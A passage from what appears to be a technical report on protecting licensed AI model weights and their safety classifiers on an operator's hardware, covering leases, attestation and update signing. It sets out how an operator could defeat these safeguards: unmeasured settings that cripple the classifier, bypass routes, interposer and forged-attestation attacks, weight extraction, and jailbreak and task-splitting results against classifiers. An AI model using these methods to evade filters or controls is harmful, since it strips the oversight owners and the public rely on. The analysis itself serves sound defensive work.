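| What the owner must accept | Delays from the operator's review | An old classifier for up to about 3 weeks | An old classifier for up to about 4 weeks, and late news of it |
| What the operator must accept | The model may stop after 18 hours without contact | The model stops if a connection is more than a week late | Regular courier trips, and perhaps days without the model after a power cut |

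At a connected site, each renewal includes a fresh attestation of the classifier's version, so the owner knows within hours which machines still run version 42. Birkholz points out that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces an attestation. The owner therefore knows only which version each machine was running when it last attested.

A site that connects only occasionally needs a lease longer than the usual gap between connections. Uptane, a standard for updating vehicle software, accounts for vehicles that stay offline long enough to miss changes of signing keys. It requires a secure way for the car's computers to know the time, and describes a manufacturer sending USB drives to owners and dealers. Under The Update Framework, a machine that has missed key changes must fetch every intermediate list of keys in order, and each list must be signed by enough holders of both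 the old and the new keys. If the AI company changed its keys three times while a site was offline, the site could still check the latest ones.

At an air-gapped site, a courier first takes the machine's attestation, with a nonce, to the AI company. The company checks it and sends back a lease and any new bundle. The machine installs the bundle and produces another attestation, which leaves with the next courier. The lease runs from the moment the machine sent the nonce, so if the round trip takes six days, a 30-day lease has 24 days left when it arrives. The site must send the next nonce by day 24 to receive a new lease before the old one expires. If the AI company publishes version 43 of the bundle just after signing the lease on day 3, the site can keep running version 42 for another 27 days.

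The operator also needs time to review the bundle before it becomes compulsory. The AI company can send a copy to the national cloud's ordinary offices on the day of publication, so staff there can finish the review before the courier reaches the isolated site.

A courier must also bring the data used to check the hardware. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows a sample certificate-status response for a GPU that is valid for only one day, so it would be two days out of date after a three-day journey. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an on-site store of reference values and certificate status that suits air-gapped systems, but the store contains only what someone last loaded into it. NVIDIA's acceptance tests require attestation to fail when verification data has expired, so a late delivery could prevent a restart even if nobody had changed anything on the machine.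 If the two sides agree to accept older data, a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked may keep working until the next delivery.

A power cut is worse than a late update, because the machine loses both the key and the lease. An on-site key service in a hardware security module could let the machine restart without a six-day round trip. The module would have to store the minimum version and the time left on the lease where the operator could not reset them.

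### The operator's fear of the update channel

A government may see every update or renewal as a chance for a foreign company to change how its ministries' software behaves or to switch it off. During a trade dispute, for example, the AI company could sign a bundle that blocks questions about the dispute, or refuse to renew the lease.

Honest mistakes can also disrupt attestation. Scott_R_Intel reported in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that, because of an oversight, Intel's verification data had required a heavier upgrade than some machines needed. NVIDIA introduced a repair that permanently turned off faulty memory channels in some GPUs. The GPUs worked normally afterwards, but the repair changed their measurements, which caused attestation to fail with older drivers. Processors that still run perfectly well also stop getting a positive result with the next round of verification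 data after Intel stops servicing them.

A second signature would protect the operator from unwanted changes. The AI company would sign the bundle, the national cloud would sign it after the review, and the loader would require both signatures. Uptane works on a similar principle, using two separate repositories and a design that should force an attacker to compromise more than one part of the system. The national cloud could refuse a stricter classifier, but only until the lease ran out.

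The second signature also limits the damage from a stolen signing key, because a thief with only the AI company's key could not install a classifier. However, if the same key signed leases, the thief could issue a lease with a minimum classifier version of one million, and no genuine classifier would be new enough. In The Update Framework, this is called a fast-forward attack, and the specified recovery is to replace the keys and delete the stored version numbers. The AI company should use different keys for leases and bundles, and the loader should reject any minimum version above the latest one that both sides have signed.

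Protecting the hospitals against a shutdown is harder, because the lease works only if the owner can let it expire. The two sides can agree to delay a shutdown or limit what it disables. The hospitals might get one seven-day reserve lease a year, though an old classifier could then stay in use for up to seven more days. The software could also keep summarising patient records after a lease expires, while blocking all other requests. Some governments will probably reject any expiry date. Without a lease, the owner has to rely on the contract to get an old classifier replaced. AI companies already differ on how much control they keep. Anthropic describes its classified deployments as static, while OpenAI has a right to update its classifiers.

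## How could an operator remove or get around the required safeguards?

An operator could get the key released to unapproved software, exploit a flaw in the approved software, break the hardware protection, or send the prohibited work to a different model. Some of these methods disable a safeguard until the model owner notices and repairs it, while others expose the weights, which the owner can't undo.

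### The suspected party owns the building

Cloud customers usually worry about hackers and dishonest administrators, and rely on the cloud company's physical security to keep outsiders away from the servers. With licensed weights, the operator that might remove the safeguards also controls the physical security. If the national cloud's management wants an unfiltered model, its technicians can open a server, attach equipment to it and take as long as they need.

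Vendors mostly design for the ordinary customer. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through by-products of computing such as timing, power use or memory access patterns) from its threat model. Cohere's *Security Model* lists side channels and deep physical access as remaining risks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, also places attacks that need possession of the running machine outside the threat model.

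*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers it reasonable to rely on a data centre's physical security for most purposes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that physical access is the threat these enclaves are meant to withstand. Schneier's objection matters more to a model owner who distrusts the operator. The data centre's physical security still helps if the operator is honest and only one of its technicians is dishonest.

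### Getting the key released to the wrong software

The operator's easiest target may be the administrator who controls key release. NVIDIA's threat model does not cover a compromised administrator, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways to compromise one, including deception, a hacked workstation, a leaked access token and recruitment as an insider. The operator needs no special access to its own machines to do this. Whoever controls the key-release policy effectively controls the key, so the owner loses control of the weights as well as the filter.

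The key service's log would show an unexplained policy change and then a key release to an unfamiliar measurement, but the attacker may already have the key by the time someone reads the log. The sample policy for the national cloud requires two of the AI company's staff to approve a change, so an attacker would have to compromise both. The company could also delay each change by a day, notify other staff of it, and keep the log where neither administrator can edit it.

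Honest staff can weaken a policy too. Suppose a driver update stops a hospital's model from starting, and an engineer at the AI company removes the driver check to restore service. If nobody puts the check back, the national cloud can use a driver with a known security flaw. Comparing the active policy with the approved one each week would reveal the change, and repeating the acceptance tests would show whether the key service still refuses altered machines.

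Requests for help with debugging need similar care. If the operator reports a fault that appears only in production, the owner may be tempted to approve a debug mode for a few days. Because debug mode exposes the weights, the owner should give debugging machines a separate key that decrypts only harmless test weights. If a debugging machine has ever received the production key, the owner should assume the weights have leaked.

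Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attacks, in which someone launches a retired image that has a known flaw and that the policy still accepts. This is a rollback, like returning to an old classifier, except that the flaw may expose the weights. The owner has to remove the old image from the policy and end the leases of machines still running it.

### Settings and plug-ins that affect the filter but are not measured

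Suppose the national cloud's classifier reads each prompt only up to a maximum number of tokens. The AI company tested it with a limit of 8,000, but the software takes the limit from an environment variable, a setting the host passes to a program at startup. A technician changes it to 10. The classifier still runs on every prompt, but it reads only the first few words and approves almost everything. The image, classifier weights and thresholds haven't changed, so their hashes still match.

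The technician needed only an ordinary administrator's account. The weights remain protected, but the filter is useless, and the owner cannot tell from the attestation. Gloria Z thinks such gaps in the measurement are perhaps the most likely failure, and cites the security company Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's private AI design, which emphasised them. Feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments can all change a program's behaviour without changing its code.

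To fix the problem in the example, the owner would put the limit in a measured file and make the software refuse any setting not on a measured list. A built-in test could catch gaps the owner missed. Before each lease renewal, the software could send several prohibited prompts through the normal route, including a long one with the dangerous request at the end, and report only whether the classifier blocked them. This would expose the ten-token limit without revealing anything from the ministries, though a test can find only the kinds of failure it covers.

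Plug-ins create the same gap when the serving software loads them from a folder outside the image. A translation plug-in that runs after the classifier could turn a harmless-looking prompt into a question about nerve agents before the model reads it. The owner should either ban plug-ins or measure each one and its position in the chain.

Gloria Z warns that software may measure a model too early, by hashing it before quantisation, which converts its weights to less precise numbers to save memory. If an unmeasured setting controls how the classifier is converted, the hash may be correct for the file on disk but not for the classifier in use. A badly designed hashing scheme could also give two different models the same hash, even if the hash function itself is secure.

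Some unmeasured inputs come from below the operating system. When a virtual machine starts, the host supplies ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and can contain small programs. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes earlier research in which the startup measurement left out these tables, so a malicious host could use them to put its own code into the guest's kernel. That code has the kernel's access, so this gap threatens the weights as well as the filter. Shen and Qin recommend stronger separation between privilege levels inside the virtual machine. The owner could also measure the tables or replace them with fixed ones in the image.

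### Flaws inside the approved software

The hardware measures software only when it loads, so the measurement stays the same if someone later uses a flaw to run other code inside the TEE. That code can skip the classifier and may also be able to copy the decrypted weights.

An operator has more ways to find such a flaw than an ordinary user. A hospital employee can send the software only prompts and files. The national cloud also controls the network and the storage, so it can send malformed replies when the software looks up an address, fetches a file or contacts the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list bugs in the code that handles each of these replies as risks, along with flaws in the guest kernel and in the libraries that run the model.

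Repeated crashes might be a sign of an attack, but the operator controls the host's logs and can blame faulty equipment. The owner can have the TEE report restarts and errors at each lease renewal. After finding a flaw, the owner patches it, approves a new image and retires the old one, but if the operator has already extracted the weights, the patch protects only future models.

A smaller software image gives an attacker fewer components to exploit. Gloria Z suggests leaving out package managers, command shells and remote login. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries the software needs. They also warn against overly permissive lists of the services the trusted execution environment may contact.

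A cap on outgoing data is less useful on the national cloud than in the owner's data centre, where separate equipment can enforce it even after someone takes over the serving software. On the national cloud, all the equipment outside the TEE belongs to the operator, so the cap would depend on the same software that the attacker controls.

An added component can open a route around the filter without any break-in, as the speed-test port did. For example, the national cloud might ask the AI company to include the cloud's monitoring agent in the image to detect outages quickly. Every minute the agent sends the model a short test question, and because the question is always harmless, the engineers let it skip the classifier. If the agent also accepts questions from outside, the operator can use it to send the model any question unfiltered. Retesting every route after each change to the image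 would reveal this mistake, and the owner could fix it by sending the agent's questions through the classifier.

Attackers can also put a malicious component into the tools that build the image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk that found enclave-building tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them. With reproducible builds, the parties can detect an alteration at one party's site, but not if the AI company, the national cloud and the auditor all use the same altered tool, because the hashes of their images will still match. The parties should agree on the hash of each tool and get it from independent sources.

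### How someone can read a memory bus that carries only encrypted data

The most widely discussed hardware attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and can observe the data travelling between processor and memory. The data is encrypted, but *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that current server processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way until the key changes. An observer who recognises a repeated pattern can sometimes work out the secret behind it.

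Intel's older trusted execution environments (TEEs) for personal computers varied the encryption with each write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, connect the loss of this feature in newer TEEs to the growth of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. They built an interposer for current DDR5 memory with second-hand equipment for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. The attacker also has to modify the host's operating system, which an operator can do at will. According to Schneier on Security, the attack takes three minutes.

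Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that Intel had certified for making attestations from machines that still had Intel's fully trusted status. Someone with that key can forge an attestation for software that is not running. In the key-release exchange, the forger could list all the approved hashes, include the fresh nonce and substitute their own public key. Every check would pass, and the key service would send the data key to a machine outside any TEE.

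Chuang and colleagues could get around NVIDIA's protection without breaking the GPU, by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. The TEE's private key for receiving the data key might be exposed in the same way, depending on how the software uses it, but AMD's own attestation key is not.

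WireTap, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, read older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM, from another team, interferes with the memory instead of only observing it. Its interposer makes two addresses point to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address. AMD's firmware now checks for such duplicates at startup and reports the check in the attestation, but Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM evades the check by creating the duplicates afterward. KU Leuven, the university of several of the researchers, says the device costs under 50 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

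### Published attacks, and what the vendors did

Intel and AMD have declined to fix the interposer attacks. Intel treats them as out of scope in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD does the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigation, and it gives the Battering RAM team the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD did make an exception for a different physical attack, on the security processor built into its chips, and released updates that it describes in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* as an extra layer of defence.

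Other recent attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked misdirects memory traffic during startup, letting a malicious host read and change an AMD virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation, with a 100% success rate. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes another software attack, StackWarp, which a malicious host can use to disrupt a protected program's execution order.

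| Attack | Platform | Access needed | Reported cost | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Motherboard and host software | Under €50 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX, third-generation Xeon with DDR4 | Motherboard and host software | About $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5. NVIDIA's confidential mode through forged Intel attestations | Motherboard and host software | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
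| Security-processor attack, 2025 | Several AMD EPYC generations | Physical access | Not stated | AMD: out of scope, but updated |
| StackWarp, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software | No special equipment | AMD: updates |
| Fabricked, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host software, during startup | No special equipment | AMD: updates |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Host software and stored firmware | No special equipment | AMD: advice to secure and reinstall firmware, no action on BadFuse |

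An owner can deal with many software flaws by requiring the updates that fix them in the release policy. For example, after Google researchers found a way to load malicious microcode, AMD released a fix that a confidential virtual machine can verify through attestation.

Shen and Qin's attack on Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, undermines that approach. Its first step, MilanLaunchy, runs unauthorised code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. The second, BadFuse, extracts the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys for every firmware version. An attacker with that secret can therefore claim to have installed any update. AMD's internal expert saw no need for action on BadFuse because it depends on the earlier flaw. But a firmware update cannot protect a secret that has already been extracted, and an operator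 can reinstall the old firmware on its own machine.

The sample policy for the national cloud accepts any genuine SEV-SNP processor with approved firmware, so it would accept a forged attestation from a Milan chip. The AI company should exclude all Milan processors.

Side channels are harder to put in a table because they often leak only part of a secret. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses host software that traces which parts of memory an Intel virtual machine uses. AMD considers such leaks known and outside its own threat model. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. *Kraken* (2026) reports that researchers detected electromagnetic signals related to a language model's weights at a distance from an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. That was a proof of concept, and extracting billions of weights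 would still be hard. It is easier if the owner has only fine-tuned an open model by adding a small set of weights, because an attacker needs only the added weights.

### Proving who holds the machine

One response to cheap interposers is to release keys only to machines controlled by trusted organisations. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity of each processor it manages, and the verifier checks that the same identity appears in the attestation. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel hardware. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD can issue keys that tie an attestation to a registered cloud provider. These schemes stop an outsider from passing off their own machine as part of a guarded data centre.

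They help much less when the organisation itself is the suspect. Sakurai does not consider attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. A certificate signed by the national cloud would prove only that the national cloud holds the machine, which the AI company already knows.

The AI company can still benefit from approving individual chips, because the national cloud would then have to tamper with one of the twenty listed machines instead of buying a spare for its laboratory. Tamper-evident seals and unannounced inspections could reveal an interposer or an opened case. But an inspector who arrives after the interposer has been removed may find nothing, and a stolen attestation key keeps working until the owner or the chip maker revokes it.

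A stronger arrangement would be a neutral data centre, where a company that neither the AI company nor the national cloud controls could hold the machines and sign the certificates. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several organisations jointly record where each chip is located, using physical witnesses and majority votes. A customer whose rules require it to keep data on its own premises could not use a neutral data centre, but it could let independent witnesses inspect its site.

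### Why one extraction ends every later condition

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over an ordinary ten-gigabit connection, someone could copy it in about 13 minutes. The copy would run on any suitable hardware without requiring a key again.

Leases, classifier updates and request limits work only if the operator runs the weights on the approved software. An operator with readable weights can run them on different software, so the AI company's next update has no effect on that copy. Anyone who buys or steals the copy can run it too.

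By contrast, an operator who exploits an unmeasured setting can run the model without the filter only until the owner fixes the flaw. The owner should therefore spend more on preventing extraction than on preventing a brief loss of the filter, and should treat any sign of a forged attestation as a possible theft of the model.

The owner can still limit the damage by encrypting each new model with a new key, refusing to release that key to the suspected operator's chips, and ending its licensing to that operator. The stolen model will also lose some of its value as open models catch up. None of this restores the required safeguards on the stolen copy, and an operator who hides the theft may receive the next model as well.

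### Sending the work to another model

The simplest way around the safeguards is to leave them in place and send refused requests to another model. If the licensed model refuses to screen political opponents, the national cloud can send the same request to an open model in the same data center. A gateway could do this automatically for every refusal. The licensed model's attestation would remain valid, and its classifier would have worked as intended.

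Withholding the key stops a second virtual machine from running the licensed model, but no condition on the licensed weights can stop that machine from running an open model instead. The operator could also divide a task, using the licensed model for harmless translation and summaries and the open model for the decisions that the licence forbids, so that each prompt to the licensed model would look ordinary.

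Detecting such substitution would require accounting for everything the operator's chips do. Gloria Z discusses measuring power and network use, and testing whether a GPU can quickly prove that it holds the declared model in memory. These ideas are meant for international agreements, where even a small share of undeclared chips matters. If an operator left 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre undeclared, those GPUs could reach one proposed treaty's limit on training in about 100 days. Running an existing model takes far less computing power, and the operator could do it in a different building or rent a service abroad.

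A model owner can still reasonably expect the safeguards to hinder biological weapons work that requires the best models, but to have little effect on sorting letters by political opinion, which many models can do.

### Which defences hold against which operator

An operator's capability depends on access and secrecy as well as skill. The Ethereum forum post describes an interposer attack as "loud", because someone has to obtain the equipment, get past the guards, install it and retrieve the data. In a dishonest company, the guards would cooperate, but anyone involved could still report the attack. A state can obtain access more quietly and may be able to order the people involved to keep it secret.

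A state could also attack the assumptions that attestation relies on. *AMD SEV-SNP* assumes, for example, that AMD's manufacturing adds no back doors and that its root keys stay secret. Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify hardware keys could produce valid attestations without having the chip. Requiring evidence from chip makers in different countries would make this harder, but few owners can choose their hardware that freely.

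The table lists operators from least to most capable, and each can also use the methods in the rows above. Any operator can use another model, whatever defences the owner chooses.

| Operator | Failures within its reach | Defences that hold | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless company | Wrong settings, missed updates, debug mode left on | Complete measurements, a strict release policy and short leases | A mistake that the owner also missed |
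| Honest company with a dishonest administrator | Unmeasured plug-ins, retired images, deception of the owner's staff | The same, plus two-person approval and the company's own guards | An unknown software flaw |
| Dishonest company with ordinary technical staff | Published attacks through host software, components that bypass the filter | Current firmware, exclusion of Milan, a small image and tests of every route | A new flaw, or hired hardware specialists |
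| Dishonest company with hardware specialists | Interposers, stolen attestation keys, readable weights | A neutral data centre. Approved chips, seals and inspections only raise the risk of being caught | Tampering between inspections |
| State | Secret flaws, altered deliveries, pressure on chip makers and the owner's staff | None reliably, except keeping the most dangerous models off its machines | Theft of the weights without any visible sign |

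## What does a valid attestation leave unproven about how the model is used?

A valid attestation shows that the machine loaded the approved classifier. It does not show that the classifier checked a particular request or judged it correctly, or that the ministries and hospitals used the answers as the licence allows. Signed records can show that the classifier ran, and tests can estimate how often it is right. Most evidence of what people did with an answer is outside the machine.

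### Four claims that need different evidence

A ministry could break the licence's acceptable-use policy while the attestation stays valid. For example, it could have the national cloud's model summarise 400 letters from citizens, then use the summaries to pick out critics of the government, which the policy forbids. The classifier would check each letter and correctly find nothing about weapons.

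| Claim | Evidence for it | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The machine loaded the approved code | An attestation that matches the reference values | Unmeasured settings, or a forged attestation |
| The classifier ran on this request | A signed record that ties the request and the answer to the measured code | A route around the classifier, or a change to the request before it reached the TEE |
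| The classifier judged correctly | Tests, and red-teaming, in which people try to get past the safeguards | New attacks and ambiguous requests |
| The use complied with the policy | Records of what people did with the answers | The answer leaves the TEE, and nothing measures what happens next |

People can easily mistake proof that a guardrail ran for proof that the model's output is safe. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* gives the example of a financial news agent whose developer has learned to fool the guardrail. The agent could send false advice with a valid proof that the guardrail had run, so the paper warns developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

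A signed record also covers only the request that reached the TEE, which may differ from the one the user sent. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses this problem for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant proposals. Before scoring, software outside the TEE strips hidden text and metadata from each proposal, because applicants might hide instructions to the model there. The signed record contains a hash of the original file, a hash of the cleaned text, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, the time, and the output. If it contained only the hash of the cleaned text, an agency could delete a paragraph that hurt or helped the proposal and still have a valid record for the rest. Including both hashes lets an applicant confirm which file the agency started from and lets an auditor repeat the cleaning.

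Hospitals on the national cloud may need the same pair of hashes if their own software rewrites prompts before encrypting them. But even a complete record shows only which model and rules processed which text. Bicakci explicitly does not claim that the resulting score is fair or scientifically correct.

### How well Constitutional Classifiers judge

Anthropic's published tests give some idea of what a strong classifier can do. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited subjects. For chemical weapons, the permitted subjects include high-school chemistry, and the prohibited ones include purifying restricted chemicals. A language model trained only to be helpful writes questions and answers on each subject. Software then translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreaks (prompts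 designed to get past safeguards). The team trains one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers. If the policy changes, they can edit the list and generate new training data.

Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the prohibited questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports described an attack that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless to a hospital.

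A later version, trained on chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% when the model relied on its own training alone. The bounty hunters had not attacked this version, so the best red-team result and the small increase in refusals come from different systems.

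One report did seem to describe a universal jailbreak. When Sharma and colleagues investigated, they found that the classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a mistake in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. If the national cloud's image had the same mistake, a signed record could accurately show that the classifier had run and flagged a prohibited answer, even though the user had read the start of it.

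The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses an exchange classifier partly because attackers had learned to scatter a question through harmless text. It also saves computing by working in two stages. A probe inside the model screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The final score for that traffic is *z* = 0.55*z*ₚ + 0.45*z*ₖ, where *z*ₚ is the probe's score and *z*ₖ is the larger classifier's. Most false alarms from the probe therefore use a little more computing instead of causing a refusal.

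Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious break if it produced answers at least half as detailed as the unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Computing overhead, with the older design as 100% | Serious breaks per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
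| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large and clear. The last row's improvement in robustness is less certain, because it is based on a single break in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours, and one more would have doubled the rate. No attack got half the detail on all eight questions.

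Attacks that succeed may also produce worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4 with hard science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. This gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Results since then

Computer Weekly reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) described AISI's testers getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

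Differences between companies are much larger. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models in July against 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed by experts. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as biology or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by experts | Average cost to find one at random |
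|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

All of these attacks were fixed in advance, so the zeros do not cover attackers who adapt to a model's replies. SC Media reported a similar result from a public bounty on Fable 5, where about 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks.

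An attestation for a weak classifier differs from one for a strong classifier only in the hash, so a licence that just required "a safety classifier" would guarantee very little. The AI company has to choose a specific classifier based on its test results, and keep testing it.

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated method had got past Constitutional Classifiers. It advised developers to watch for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. On the national cloud, only software in the TEE could keep the request history this requires, and suspending an account would achieve little if the operator could open another.

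### What the error rates mean for ten million requests

Suppose 100 of the national cloud's 10 million requests are prohibited. The classifier catches 95% of prohibited requests (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.05% of lawful ones (its false-positive rate). Both rates are illustrative. The 0.05% in Anthropic's table is the share of all traffic flagged, including any correct flags.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
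|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Lawful | About 5,000 | About 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |

The classifier misses five prohibited requests. The share of flags that are correct is 95 ÷ (95 + 5,000), or just under 2%. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are prohibited, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Because *p* is tiny, the false-positive rate affects this share far more than the recall does. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about one lawful request in 105,000, compared with one in 2,000 now.

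False flags are tolerable if the system only blocks requests. One lawful request in 2,000 fails, and the user rewords it or does without. But if each flag also sent a report to the AI company, about 98 of every 100 reports would concern someone who had done nothing wrong. Checking all the flags at five minutes each would take about 425 hours, and the reviewers would have to read patients' data to do it.

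Some users would be wrongly flagged more often than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. If microbiologists made 20,000 of the 10 million requests and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of theirs, they would get 1,000 of the 5,000 false refusals.

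Anthropic accepted a much worse rate to release Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company at first deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. An August update cut these diversions by about 85%, but questions about virology and toxicology still go to the weaker model. The AI company could offer the national cloud the same compromise by including a second, less capable model in the image, so a hospital would get some answer instead of an error.

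Closing one gap can also cause more false flags. After researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to find software flaws, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The figure of five missed requests holds only if nobody tries again. If each new wording of a question had an independent 5% chance of passing, someone who tried 20 wordings would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Getting help with every step of a long project is harder. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance, based on their most successful red-teamer, of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a process would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about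 0.6%. Retries would raise that chance too, so the request limit also makes the classifier more effective by restricting them.

### Attesting a test result as well as the code

Some researchers use attestation to prove a test result. A public test program *f* runs in a TEE on a test set *x* with a secret classifier *s*, and produces a score *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). The hardware signs the measurement of *f* together with a hash of *x* and *r*. The result must also include a hash of *s*, so that the parties can compare it with the hash in the release policy.

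*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* briefly reviews three systems that take this approach. Laminator (2024) and PAL\*M (2026) attest properties of a model such as its performance, and PAL\*M is intended for large generative models. Attestable Audits (2025) attests the results of safety benchmarks. Each signed result proves that a specific program, run on a specific model and test set, produced the reported score, and that nobody edited the score afterwards.

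The main alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model or the data. It would remove the need to trust the chip maker, but Bicakci thinks it requires too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights. A test in a TEE takes roughly as much computation as the same test elsewhere, plus the TEE's overhead, and the owner has to run it only once for each version of the classifier.

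Suppose an auditor tests version 43 on 1,000 prohibited prompts and it blocks 950. The attestation makes the 95% figure a trustworthy report of that test. If new prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, the true recall would probably be between 93.6% and 96.4%. But attackers look for the 5% that pass instead of choosing prompts at random, and once they find a method that works, they can use it every time.

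Measuring rare errors requires much larger tests. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a test of 5,000 lawful government prompts would produce only two or three false flags on average, and would have about an 8% chance of producing none. The ministries could not tell from such a test whether the classifier refused one request in 2,000 or one in 10,000. They would need about 200,000 prompts to see 100 false flags.

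A classifier can also score so well on a test that the test can no longer show whether the next version is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model's classifiers fully saturated the company's own test of harmful hacking requests, but Anthropic does not expect them to be perfectly robust. An owner might also train a classifier on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. The auditor can prevent this by keeping the questions secret, which running the test in a TEE allows, and by replacing them regularly.

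Attested scores are probably most useful to the ministries, since the AI company can already test its own classifier. The ministries could refuse to sign an update unless it came with an attested score on their own prompts. That score would be good evidence of how often the new version refuses ordinary work, because ordinary work changes less from month to month than attackers' methods do.

### What a content filter cannot see

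A classifier that makes no mistakes can still fail to prevent a prohibited use when neither the prompt nor the answer contains the fact that makes the use prohibited.

A user may split a prohibited task into requests that are each permitted. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours trying to make it reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible bypasses of its safeguards. One turned out to be permitted work. In the other ten, Anthropic found that the testers had divided the task into defensive or educational requests that its policy allows, such as writing fixes and tests for those fixes, so the classifier had no reason to block any single request.

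The TEE could keep each account's recent requests and run a classifier on them together. The ministries would have to accept that the machine stored their prompts for longer, even if nobody could read them. A user could still spread the requests over several accounts.

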